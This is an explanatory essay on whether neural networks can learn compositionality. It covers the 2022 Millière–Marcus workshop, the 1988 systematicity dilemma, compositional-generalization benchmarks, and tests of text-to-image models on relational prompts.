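# Raphaël Millière on compositionality in neural networks and the 2022 workshop with Gary Marcus

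## The 2022 workshop and the question it asked

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of a complex expression's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. Philosophers and linguists use it to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. The principle has become a point of dispute in artificial intelligence because neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots and image generators, learn from examples and start out with no explicit rules for combining parts. On 29 and 30 June 2022, Raphaël Millière and Gary Marcus held an online workshop, "The Challenge of Compositionality for AI", on whether such networks can still learn to combine parts in this way.

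Millière, a philosopher of AI and cognitive science, worked at Columbia University at the time and is now an associate professor at the University of Oxford. He argues that neural networks can learn to combine familiar parts into new wholes without built-in symbolic rules. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, emeritus at New York University. Hoffmann, who interviewed him in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, ranks him among the best-known sceptics of generative AI. Marcus holds that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, fails at compositionality, and he favours a hybrid architecture that joins neural networks with built-in symbolic components.

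### The dilemma of 1988

In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus calls the debate between neural networks and symbol manipulation, which treats thinking as a kind of algebra, perhaps the most fundamental in AI for nearly 70 years. Compositionality enters this debate through two features of language, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Productivity is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences from a finite stock of words and rules. Systematicity is the link between related abilities. For example, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry".

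Compositionality is the classic explanation of both. If understanding "Jerry loves Paul" means knowing three words and a rule about who goes in which place, the same knowledge is enough to understand "Paul loves Jerry" and any number of longer sentences. Someone who has only memorized whole sentences from a phrasebook may understand one of the two and not the other.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this explanation against neural networks, then called connectionist systems. Their argument is a dilemma, which Millière and Buckner (2024) describe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If networks lack representations made of discrete, meaningful constituents, a network might still happen to learn both sentences about Jerry and Paul. But nothing in its design would explain why one ability comes with the other, and with different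 training it might have acquired only one. If a network is sensitive to structure in the right way, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that it must be carrying out rule-based computation over discrete symbols. The network would then implement a symbolic system whose rules explain its abilities, much as the rules of arithmetic explain the answers that a pocket calculator's chip produces.

The first horn of the dilemma matters to engineers, since a system that can process "Jerry loves Paul" but has trouble with "Paul loves Jerry" is a bad product. The second is an objection about explanation, which an engineer could accept without worry. Philosophers have more reason to find it interesting, because it assumes that symbols and rules are the only way to get systematic behaviour. Millière denies this. The abstract of a talk he gave at the Australian National University states that classical (that is, symbolic)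 models "are not the only route to systematicity".

### The dispute of spring 2022

On 10 March 2022 the magazine Nautilus published Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It opens with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who said that people should stop training radiologists because networks would read scans better within five years. Marcus used the forecast to warn about the field's overconfidence. The timing was awkward for him, because striking new models followed within weeks, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and Google's language model PaLM. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, these models set off a public debate, much of it on Twitter, about how close general AI was. Marcus maintained that deep learning still failed at compositionality.

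Millière replied in April with a thread of 25 posts that distinguished two kinds of composition. Semantic composition combines word meanings with little help from grammar. For example, a system that knows what avocados and chairs look like needs little else to draw a sensible "avocado chair". In syntactic composition, grammar or word order decides the result. "A red cube on top of a blue cube" contains the same words as "a blue cube on top of a red cube", so a system that registers only which words occur cannot tell them apart. To draw the first correctly, a system has to attach "red" to the upper cube and keep it there, which researchers call variable binding. A model can be good at semantic composition and poor at syntactic composition, and Millière judged the blanket charge of failure not entirely fair. He left open whether syntactic composition would require a hybrid architecture.

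In the thread, Millière conceded a good deal to Marcus, and the two also agreed about scaling maximalism. This is the view that larger models, more data and more computing power will by themselves bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. The bluntest statement of it came in May, after DeepMind had presented Gato, a single network that handled text, images and robot movements. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* quotes a post in which Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote that solving the problems of scale "is what will deliver AGI". De Freitas added that philosophy about symbols was not needed, since big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them.

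Marcus replied to this view more than once. In a later post, he argued that the world might not have enough computing power to test it, and that some important tasks might not improve with scale at all. One example was understanding indirect answers, such as knowing that "I wore gloves" means no when the question is "Did you leave fingerprints?"

Millière's objections were narrower. In a June 2022 interview with the podcast The Inside View, excerpted in a post titled *Raphael Milliere on Generalization and Scaling Maximalism*, he called the claim that scale is all you need, read literally, "literally false or absurd". DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato had all required at least minor changes to the design of the network, and Gato had also required a way to present very different kinds of data in one format. He also objected to the graphs that scaling maximalists like to show, which plot model or dataset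 size against error in predicting the next piece of text. That error is at best a proxy for intelligence in some narrow sense. He said a system much like the models of the day, with minimal changes, would give him pause if it reached human level on the hardest benchmarks then available.

Millière and Marcus both reject scaling maximalism, but rejecting it doesn't commit anyone to built-in symbols. There are many positions between "just make it bigger" and "add a symbolic component", and Millière's is one of them. In the interview he said that no system can learn without some inductive bias, meaning assumptions that it brings to the data, and that the real question is how much of this and how much prior knowledge it needs. Marcus thinks it needs machinery for manipulating symbols. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) reports him still arguing that pure language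 models will not reach AGI without such machinery.

### Nine speakers in two days

The workshop gave each day its own question. The first day's was why compositionality matters for AI, and four people spoke.

Marcus talked about compositionality and natural language understanding. His reading list included Marcus (2020), *The Next Decade in AI*, which proposes a hybrid approach centred on cognitive models and reasoning instead of ever larger training sets. Allyson Ettinger of the University of Chicago argued that composition is the only alternative to memorising infinitely many sentences, and warned that shallow shortcuts can create a strong illusion of composition; her slides are titled *Shades of meaning composition*. Paul Smolensky of Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research, who had debated Fodor and Pylyshyn at MIT in March 1988, called for representations that are both compositional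 and continuous, like the numbers inside a network. Millière (2022), in *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency*, argued that networks can behave compositionally without the part-whole structure of symbolic systems if their design, training objective, size and data are right.

Five speakers addressed the second day's question, whether language models can handle compositionality. In *Are Neural Networks Compositional, and How Do We Even Know?*, Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta AI asked how to tell which departures from compositionality are harmful, and how compositional language itself is. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google answered "It depends!" in *Successes and Failures of Compositionally in Neural Networks for Language*. Linzen said that language models do much more than memorise, but are less impressive when they have to transfer what they know to a new task.

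Stephanie Chan of DeepMind presented *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, a paper she wrote with Santoro and colleagues. It studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input. Chan treated this as a narrow form of compositionality. In-context learning arose only in transformers trained on data in which items come in bursts and many are rare, as with words in ordinary text. Transformers, the network design behind current language models, use attention to move information between positions in a text. Large scale was not necessary, which bears directly on that spring's argument.

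Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Google argued in *No One Metric is Enough!* (2022) that behavioural tests alone cannot show whether a network is compositional. The last speaker, Brenden Lake of New York University and Meta AI, gave a talk called *Human-like compositional generalization through meta-learning*. He found that networks still struggled on tests of systematicity, but that they can generalise much as people do if they are trained on a long series of small, changing tasks. Lake and Baroni published a later version of this work in *Nature* as *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023).

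### What would count as an answer

Several of the speakers knew they were asking slightly different questions. Two years earlier, in *Compositionality Decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues had attributed part of the controversy to a lack of agreement about what it means for a neural network to be compositional.

Millière started from the linguist Barbara Partee's formulation of compositionality, in which the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of the way they combine syntactically. He found this underspecified because it leaves open what counts as a part, whether each expression has a single meaning, and how strictly the parts determine the whole. He also considered it inadequate for natural language, given common background assumptions. He replaced it with a weaker principle that for some complex expressions, if not all, the parts and the syntactic structure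 at least partly determine the meaning of the whole.

Idioms are a reason for the hedge "some". Hupkes showed, for example, the sentence "You guys are out of your minds!", which a good Dutch translator renders with a Dutch idiom, while a word-for-word translation is nonsense about being out of one's head. The hedge "partly" allows for background knowledge. The words "avocado" and "chair" and their order don't settle whether the chair is shaped like an avocado or is a place to put one.

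Even Partee's version of the principle is very easy for a network to satisfy. Pavlick pointed out that neural networks meet it by construction, since everything they compute is a function of their inputs. Ettinger gave the example of representing each word as a list of numbers and a sentence as the average of those lists. The average is a function of the parts, but it is the same for "the waitress served the customer" and "the customer served the waitress", so it doesn't record who served whom. Ettinger and colleagues had used such averages as a control in 2018, when they trained classifiers to identify facts about a sentence from its numerical representation. From the averages, a classifier could tell which words a sentence contained with 100% accuracy, but who did what to whom with only 51.3%, about the level of guessing. Four trained sentence encoders scored between 50.1% and 63.7% on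 the second task, so their representations also held rather little of that information.

For this reason, Millière's weak principle is best read as a claim about language. It describes what a competent system has to handle but doesn't provide a test of whether a given network can handle it. For that, he drew a further distinction between compositional behaviour and compositional representations.

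Behaviour concerns inputs and outputs. If the input is "Man bites dog" and the question is who needs urgent care, the right answer is the dog, but a system that relied on which words usually appear together would pick the man. Representations concern what happens between input and output: whether the system builds new internal states by combining simpler ones, and in what sense it combines them. Symbolic systems do this by classical constituency, where a complex representation literally contains its parts whenever it occurs, but Millière thinks there is another way to combine them.

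A network can pass a test of compositional behaviour without having compositional representations, and it can fail the test despite having them. Pavlick's talk explains this most clearly. For example, a network trained on blue squares and red circles might be tested on whether it recognises a blue circle. It may pass without representing colour and shape separately. Blue circles may have been in its training data, which nobody can fully inspect for large models. Or the network may place the new picture somewhere between the ones it was trained on, and in Pavlick's words, "in between" is not the same as "composed of". A network that does represent colour and shape separately may still fail because it detects them poorly, or because it was trained on so many red circles that it predicts one even when the circle is blue.

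Better tests can remove some of the doubt. Ettinger described one in which a model reads that Sebastian lives in France and must name the capital of Sebastian's country. A model could answer "Paris" without understanding the text, by naming the capital of whichever country was mentioned last. If the text adds that Rowan lives in Indonesia and Daniel in Chile, this shortcut stops working. Such controls make behavioural evidence much stronger, and it is the right evidence for learning what a system can do. However, they cannot reveal which of several possible mechanisms produced a correct answer.

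Resolving the 1988 dilemma requires both kinds of evidence, one for each horn. If networks behave systematically on well-controlled tests, the claim that they cannot do so is false. But a defender of the second horn could accept even a perfect score and would say that the network had learned to implement a symbolic system. Only examining the network's internals could show whether this is so. Millière and Buckner stress, however, that finding information in a network's internal activity does not prove that the network uses it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too.

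Pavlick reported an attempt of this kind, made with Charles Lovering on networks that classify simple drawings. The drawings belonged to 18 categories, each combining a shape, a layout and a type of stroke. A classifier trained to detect the layout from the network's internal activity on some categories could also detect it on others, which suggests that the network reuses one representation of layout across categories. When Lovering and Pavlick erased the layout information, shape and stroke could still largely be detected. They then tested whether the network's classification of the whole drawing depended on these representations of its parts, the question that matters most for the second horn. Pavlick described the results of that test as "very much in progress".

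## Tests of whether language models combine meanings in new ways

Tests of behaviour have produced far more results than studies of what happens inside networks. Millière, Dimitri Coelho Mollo, Charles Rathkopf and Catherine Stinson contributed one such test, a task on conceptual combination, to BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Millière presented it at the workshop as a test of semantic composition, which he called "syntax-light" compositionality.

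### Combining concepts

The task addressed a claim from Lake and Murphy's *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021) that people combine word meanings flexibly, in ways that the language systems of the time could not. One of their examples is "apartment dog", which most people would guess is a fairly small dog. Neither word means small, so people infer the size from what they know about apartments and dogs.

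Familiar phrases are a poor test of whether a language model can combine meanings in new ways. Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 was very good at explaining existing noun compounds. But its training text contained many of those compounds in contexts that give away their meaning, so Coil and Shwartz also tested rare or new ones, such as "chocolate crocodile".

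Some BIG-bench questions use invented words. One defines "binne" as any furry animal with four legs and "bam" as a simple sort of dwelling, then asks which of several sentences best characterises binne bams. The solver has to work out that a binne bam is something like a kennel, and can't rely on remembering how people use the phrase.

Human participants averaged 83.2 out of 100 on the task. GPT-3 did poorly, but Google's PaLM came close to the human average when its prompt included five worked examples. This is evidence that Lake and Murphy's claim does not describe a permanent limit on language models.

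This evidence isn't very precise, though, because the task has only 103 questions. At an accuracy of around 80%, chance alone can move a score by seven or eight percentage points in either direction. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) add in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* that the questions are all multiple choice and test only emergent properties, which belong to a combination but not to its parts. For example, a peeled apple is white, though neither "peeled" nor "apple" suggests white.

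Their own dataset, CCPT, has 12,315 items and also covers properties that a combination cancels (a rotten apple is no longer crisp) or inherits (an apple on a toothpick is still red). They found unfamiliar phrases by searching a large body of text for comparisons, such as an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick", and discarding stock expressions.

The models had trouble inventing a phrase with a given emergent property. If the noun is "apple" and the property is "rare", "a blue apple" is a good answer, because apples are common and "blue" doesn't mean rare. OpenAI's o1 and the other models often chose a phrase in which one of the parts already had the property. The BIG-bench task tests only whether models can pick the best description of a binne bam, which is apparently easier than inventing a combination to fit a description. The o1 version in the study dates from December 2024,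 so its failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Holding combinations back from training

Syntactic composition is harder to test in a large language model, because researchers don't control its training data. Linzen gave the example of testing whether a model trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject can also handle the word as an object. But it's hard to believe that the web text used to train Google's T5 model contained no sentence in which someone saw a hedgehog.

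Researchers therefore often train a network from scratch on a small artificial dataset and hold some combinations back for the test. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018, the network translates commands into sequences of actions, such as "walk twice" into I_WALK I_WALK. In one version of the test, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, as I_JUMP, while the other verbs also appear in longer commands. The network then has to translate commands such as "walk after jump twice" into I_JUMP I_JUMP I_WALK. To do this, it must apply "twice" to "jump", though it has seen "twice" only with other verbs, and put the jumping first because of "after".

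Anyone who knows the other commands would find this easy. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that the early networks had high accuracy on their training data but "failed catastrophically" on new combinations of known parts.

Two later datasets use the same method. PCFG, by Hupkes and colleagues, consists of instructions for editing strings of symbols, for example by repeating or reversing them. In COGS, by Najoung Kim and Linzen, models translate English sentences into a logical notation that records who did what to whom. SCAN and COGS remain standard benchmarks, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses both.

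At the workshop, Millière conceded that the initial results on these tests were "somewhat underwhelming". He then showed how much small changes to the networks' design had improved the results, citing work by Ontañón and colleagues and by Csordás and colleagues. One such change was to how a transformer encodes the position of each word. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before the changes | After |
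|---|---|---|
| SCAN, with longer outputs than in training | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| PCFG, productivity | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| PCFG, systematicity | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| COGS | 0.35 | 0.80 |

These figures are out of date, but they still matter to the argument with Marcus. The changes did not add a symbolic component, so the lack of one cannot explain all the earlier failures.

### New words and new structures

The COGS score averages over two kinds of generalization that Linzen considers fundamentally different. Lexical generalization means using a familiar word in a new context, as with the hedgehog. Structural generalization means combining familiar structures in a new way. For example, during training a network might see phrases like "on the table" only as part of the object, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", and then be tested on "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase is part of the subject.

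Only three of the 21 kinds of test item in COGS are structural. A network could fail all three, get everything else right and still score 0.86, so a score of 0.80 gives almost no information about structural generalization. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are nearly perfect at lexical generalization on such benchmarks but fail almost completely at structural generalization, for instance when prepositional phrases are nested more deeply than in training ("the cake on the table in the kitchen by the door").

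Millière and Buckner also describe later work that traces part of this failure to accidental regularities in the benchmark's training data, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sequence. If phrases like "on the table" only come late, a network can learn their position instead of their function. Removing such links from the training data, without changing what the sentences mean, made standard transformers significantly better at structural generalization.

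More varied training data can have an even larger effect. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that greater variety raised a transformer's accuracy on a structural task in COGS from about 2% to above 90%. A near-zero score on COGS may therefore reflect a narrow training set more than a limit of the transformer. The study also adds structural tests to SCAN, which originally had none. It holds back one construction of a given type, such as one kind of phrase, and varies how many others of that type the network sees in training.

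Linzen asked whether structural generalization is useful to a model that has seen billions of English sentences, with nearly all possible structures. It may not be for ordinary English, but he also pointed out that language models need vastly more words than people do, and that many practical tasks come with only a small set of examples. The better reason to care about the problem seems to be that a network with a bias towards compositional solutions could learn the right thing from much less data.

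### Practising on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni tried to instil such a bias through training alone. Their 2023 study, which grew out of the work Lake presented at the workshop, trains a standard transformer with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. The training consists of 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them.

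*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains the task with an example like this. Suppose "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one and "kiki" a blue one. "Dax blicket" means three red discs, and "fep blicket" three green ones. The network has to output the meaning of "kiki blicket", three blue discs, although it has seen "kiki" only by itself. Memorising the words doesn't help, because "blicket" may mean something else in another episode. The skill that helps in every episode is inferring what a word does from a few examples and applying it to a new case.

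Millière and Buckner report that the trained network matched human accuracy on new instructions and reproduced characteristic human errors. Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge.

Two groups of critics then examined the network and were not convinced. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) looked at the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. They found that, ignoring labels and colours, 179 of the episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised these patterns and filled in the labels.

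They also found episodes that the network handled badly, with success rates of 41%, 52% and 54% in the worst three. In the worst, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but the network could have learned what "thrice" meant from several other examples.

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the original examples but tested the network on 100 new strings. It was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25. Its accuracy also depended on details that should not matter, such as which colour it had seen only in isolation. For one type of string, it was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, though the gap narrowed when they shuffled the order of the examples.

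The rules in training always produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn a rule that repeats a disc nine times, or one that leaves a single disc as it is. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably handle four repetitions either. This last result is the most damaging, because the failure at nine might be due to output length, whereas four is in the middle of the training range.

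This case has a gap because the human participants never saw the new strings. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, which is easy to believe for four repetitions, but they did not test it. Millière and Buckner think that the dispute depends on what the network is supposed to model. An ideal symbolic system would make no such mistakes, but people are sometimes unsystematic too. If the network is supposed to model people, its errors refute Lake and Baroni only if people don't make them. Failing on "four times" after learning "three times" and "five times" looks like such an error.

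It is also unclear how far the study applies to large language models. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) present findings suggesting that ordinary pretraining on text can be seen as a kind of meta-learning, which may give models compositional abilities in a similar way. Goodale and Mascarenhas counter that GPT-4 got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, according to the study's supplementary material. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

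### When scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, asked whether a network needs a special curriculum. They used a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, which has no attention mechanism. Each task is a mathematical function computed by a small network. To make that network's weights, they took up to K of M available modules, each a matrix of weights, multiplied each by a coefficient and added them up. The perceptron receives a description of the task and an input, and has to produce the same output as the small network.

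The number of possible tasks grows roughly as M to the power K, so memorising them all soon becomes impractical. Redhardt and colleagues trained the perceptron on some of the tasks and tested it on the others. Its performance on the unseen tasks improved as they increased the number of tasks and the size of the network. With 16 modules and up to three per task, it reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction. This held for six ways of describing the task, including written instructions and a handful of examples. The number of training tasks the network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

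They supported this with a proof that a perceptron can imitate any task family of this kind to within an error of ε using on the order of M/ε² neurons. The number of neurons thus grows only in proportion to M, the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. The proof establishes only that a compact solution exists. The evidence that training will find it comes from the experiments.

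The result depends on the training tasks covering the possible combinations well enough. A network can't learn a module that never appears in training, and it can fail even when every module appears. Suppose modules A and B appear only with each other, and C and D only with each other. Then the training data don't determine what A and C do together, because different task families fit the data equally well. Performance also drops when some modules appear only rarely, but not when a few are very common.

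When the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, its title was more cautious: *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. The caution is justified because, with real text or images, researchers mostly don't know what the underlying modules are, so they cannot check whether the training data cover them. The finding still supports the argument Millière made at the workshop, but it gives less support to scaling maximalists, since more data of the wrong kind would not help.

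### Rules, memory or shortcuts

Millière and Buckner call the findings on compositional generalization nuanced and say that researchers still disagree about how to interpret them. Evidence on current models is harder to find. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) describes large language models as still unreliable when familiar parts occur in new combinations, but only as background. The paper itself analyzes the COGS benchmark.

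A model could get even a very high score by using a shortcut of the kind Ettinger warned about. Linzen gave the example of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. After training on a standard set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it always predicted that "The lawyer advised the judge" implies "The judge advised the lawyer". A model that predicts that one sentence implies another whenever they share their words will do well on any test where that happens to be the right answer.

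A model could also pass a test from memory. Russin and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has learned each of the 100 sentences separately. The two would behave identically on those sentences. Evans suggested teaching both speakers a new name in one sentence and checking whether they understand it with the other nine predicates. SCAN runs essentially the same test with the word "jump".

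A speaker who passes Evans's test has not merely memorised a list, but may not have used a general rule either. As with Pavlick's blue circle, the speaker may have passed by treating the new name like the most similar old one.

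## Image generators and the dispute over "horse rides astronaut"

Some of the best-known failures of syntactic composition in 2022 came from image generators. DALL-E 2 could draw a convincing "avocado chair" but could not reliably draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube". *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced DALL-E 2, lists the cube problem among the model's limitations and reports that GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator, had less trouble with it.

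### How an encoder can lose the colours

On 24 May 2022, the day after Google presented a rival generator called Imagen, Millière posted an explanation of this contrast based on the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that the generator uses to make the picture. DALL-E 2 used the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions (400 million pairs for the first version). CLIP turns a caption into one list of numbers and a picture into another. Training makes the two lists more similar if the caption belongs to the picture and less similar if it doesn't.

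Matching captions to pictures, as CLIP is trained to do, rarely requires grammar. If the caption is "a red cube on top of a blue cube" and the other pictures show a beach, a dog and a plate of pasta, the words "red", "blue" and "cube" are enough to find the right picture, whichever cube is on top. Millière therefore thought CLIP would learn the things people tend to mention online, such as common objects and the style of a picture, but was unlikely to preserve number, relative position and variable binding.

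The image stage cannot make up for this. DALL-E 2 generates images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges, filling in details that fit the encoding. If the encoding is much the same for both arrangements of the cubes, the diffusion model lacks the information to reliably produce the one the user wanted.

OpenAI's paper offers a similar hypothesis. In its tests, the image stage swapped colours between objects when rebuilding pictures from their CLIP encodings. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reported that CLIP could recognise attributes such as colour but did no better than chance at matching them to the right objects. Imagen and another generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes did better than chance.

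It is less clear where CLIP loses the information. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) traces the loss to the text encoder. The version that did best in its tests had also been trained to reject captions with shuffled words, which made word order matter. This fits Millière's view that the training task is the cause. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) instead locates the problem in the link between text and pictures. If that is right, CLIP's encodings contain more information about binding than Millière assumed, but not in a form that helps to match words with pictures.

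Imagen used a different encoder, T5-XXL, a Google language model trained on text alone. Millière pointed out that it was much larger than CLIP's and had been trained on much more text. Its training task was also different. T5 learned to restore missing pieces of text, and knowing who did what to whom often helps with that.

Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, trained two image models of the same size, one with T5-XXL as its text encoder and one with CLIP. They tested both on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, and raters thought the T5-XXL pictures matched the prompts better in every category. The researchers also found that enlarging the encoder helped much more than enlarging the image model. The comparison between T5-XXL and CLIP is the best evidence for Millière's explanation, because only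 the encoder differed, but it does not show whether the encoder's size, training text or training task made the difference.

Millière conceded that raters put the full Imagen system slightly below DALL-E 2 in one DrawBench category, which came from Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson and included prompts such as "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter". He also conceded that the whole test had only 200 prompts, which had not been constructed systematically. With about 18 prompts per category, a small difference in either direction means little.

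### Rewording the prompt

In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus was unimpressed by Imagen's language skills. Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse well, a picture that had become a symbol of the new image generators, but all four of its published attempts at "a horse riding an astronaut" failed. People on Twitter suggested that it failed because it had common sense about what horses do, or because of its training pictures. Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, then showed that Imagen could draw the scene if the prompt described it in the right way.

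Marcus argued that if Imagen can draw the scene, its drawing ability is not the obstacle. He concluded that the failure "can only have one explanation", which is that the system does not understand the plain prompt. He also doubted that it understood "an astronaut riding a horse", and suggested that it might do something like keyword matching and draw the usual arrangement of an astronaut, a horse and some riding. Google had not given him access to Imagen, and he admitted that he was doing "science from the tea leaves".

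Marcus and Millière agree that the models go wrong in turning the prompt into an image, but they disagree about whether a better encoder would help. Marcus saw no relevant difference between Imagen and DALL-E 2, since both treat the prompt as a string of words. Neither derives a syntactic tree, the branching diagram linguists use to show how the words in a sentence group together.

The comparison of encoders counts against Marcus on this point. If the two designs did not differ in any relevant way, raters would have had no reason to prefer T5-XXL in all 11 categories. But "horse rides astronaut" is a problem for Millière's side, because Imagen failed on that prompt even with the better encoder.

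Marcus's inference from the reworded prompt is also inconclusive, because a generator might correctly represent who is riding whom and still be so biased towards the familiar scene that it draws the reverse only when the prompt is more explicit. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) found such a bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The more often a scene such as "astronaut riding horse" occurred in the training data, the better the model drew it and the worse it drew the reverse.

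*Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an even more telling example. Generators fail at "mouse chasing cat" but succeed at "mouse chasing boy", which is about as rare. Keyword matching does not explain the success well, since a boy chasing a mouse is surely the more ordinary picture. It seems that the models pick up who is chasing whom, but that a very familiar opposite scene can override this. Failing at "mouse chasing cat" is still a failure of systematicity, however odd the scene is.

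*CCG Diffusion* (2026) gives some support to Marcus's point about trees. It uses a grammatical analysis of the prompt to steer a diffusion model. With two different image models, it did better than its base method at matching attributes to objects, placing objects and generating the right number of them. Explicit grammar can therefore help, though a network might still learn to do without it.

Other recent generators write out a plan of the picture before drawing it. *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (Gonuguntla, 2026) found that one of them followed strange layouts better than familiar ones. When the plan contradicted the text, the model duplicated or fused objects. In this model at least, drawing an unusual scene was not the difficulty, as both Marcus and Millière would have expected.

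### Controlled tests of DALL-E 2 and its successor

The dispute over "horse rides astronaut" was based on a few pictures. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) gave DALL-E 2 75 short prompts, five for each of 15 relations such as "in", "under", "kicking" and "helping". They chose what to put in each relation at random, with some restrictions, from a list of 12 objects and agents, so many of the scenes were unusual. They collected 18 pictures per prompt, 1,350 in all, and had 169 people select the ones that matched the prompt.

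Average agreement was only 22%, and no relation scored above 50%. "Touching" scored highest, but agreement varied widely between prompts. People accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suspected that the training data contained many pictures like the first, so even DALL-E 2's successes might not show that it understood the relation.

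Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena that young children master, with five sets of prompts for each. The scores they list average 5% for passives, 20% for coordination, about a third for word order and 50% for ambiguous sentences. For "the man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice", every picture showed the man with orange juice.

These figures are rough, because most prompts had only four pictures. Some of the scoring was strict. "The plate was broken by the woman" scored 0% because no woman was visible, but a picture of a broken plate isn't a bad illustration. Leivada and colleagues concluded that the failures reflect a qualitative difference between human language processing and current AI. Testing a single model cannot establish this, particularly when its text encoder could plausibly explain the failures.

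Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, repeated Conwell and Ullman's test with DALL-E 3. They reworded 25 of the prompts, mostly to satisfy OpenAI's content rules, and made sure GPT-4 did not revise them before they reached DALL-E 3. Agreement rose for every relation they compared. For "in", "on" and "near", it went from below 40% to above 80%.

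They then swapped the participants in 30 prompts, so that, for example, a rabbit chased a tiger, and agreement fell significantly. The drop was large for "in", "on" and "chasing" but almost absent for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. DALL-E 3 also did poorly on most combinations of two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". The model had the weakness Marcus had described, but in a milder form.

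Marcus found the same when he retried "horse rides astronaut", adding a bowl of cherries to make the prompt new. DALL-E 3 failed on his one attempt. Someone else got Google's Gemini to draw the scene, but only after rewording the prompt several times.

### A bet on five prompts

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected such problems to go away soon. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would pass a test of five prompts by June 2025. One prompt was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of a model's ten attempts was right in every detail.

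After three months, he announced victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on three Imagen pictures. He called them "some evidence that simple scaling and normal progress are enough for compositionality gains". Surge AI, a company that evaluates models with human raters, then had ten people judge the pictures, and only the prompt about a cat in a top hat clearly passed. When 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, which is little evidence that the new encoder had solved the problem.

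In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) objected that the test used very few prompts (five), that its standard of one success in ten attempts was generous, and that Alexander had tried several models and picked the best result. Marcus preferred Winoground, a benchmark in which models must match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order. People scored about 90% on it, while none of the models tested did much better than chance. Alexander withdrew his claim and let the bet continue.

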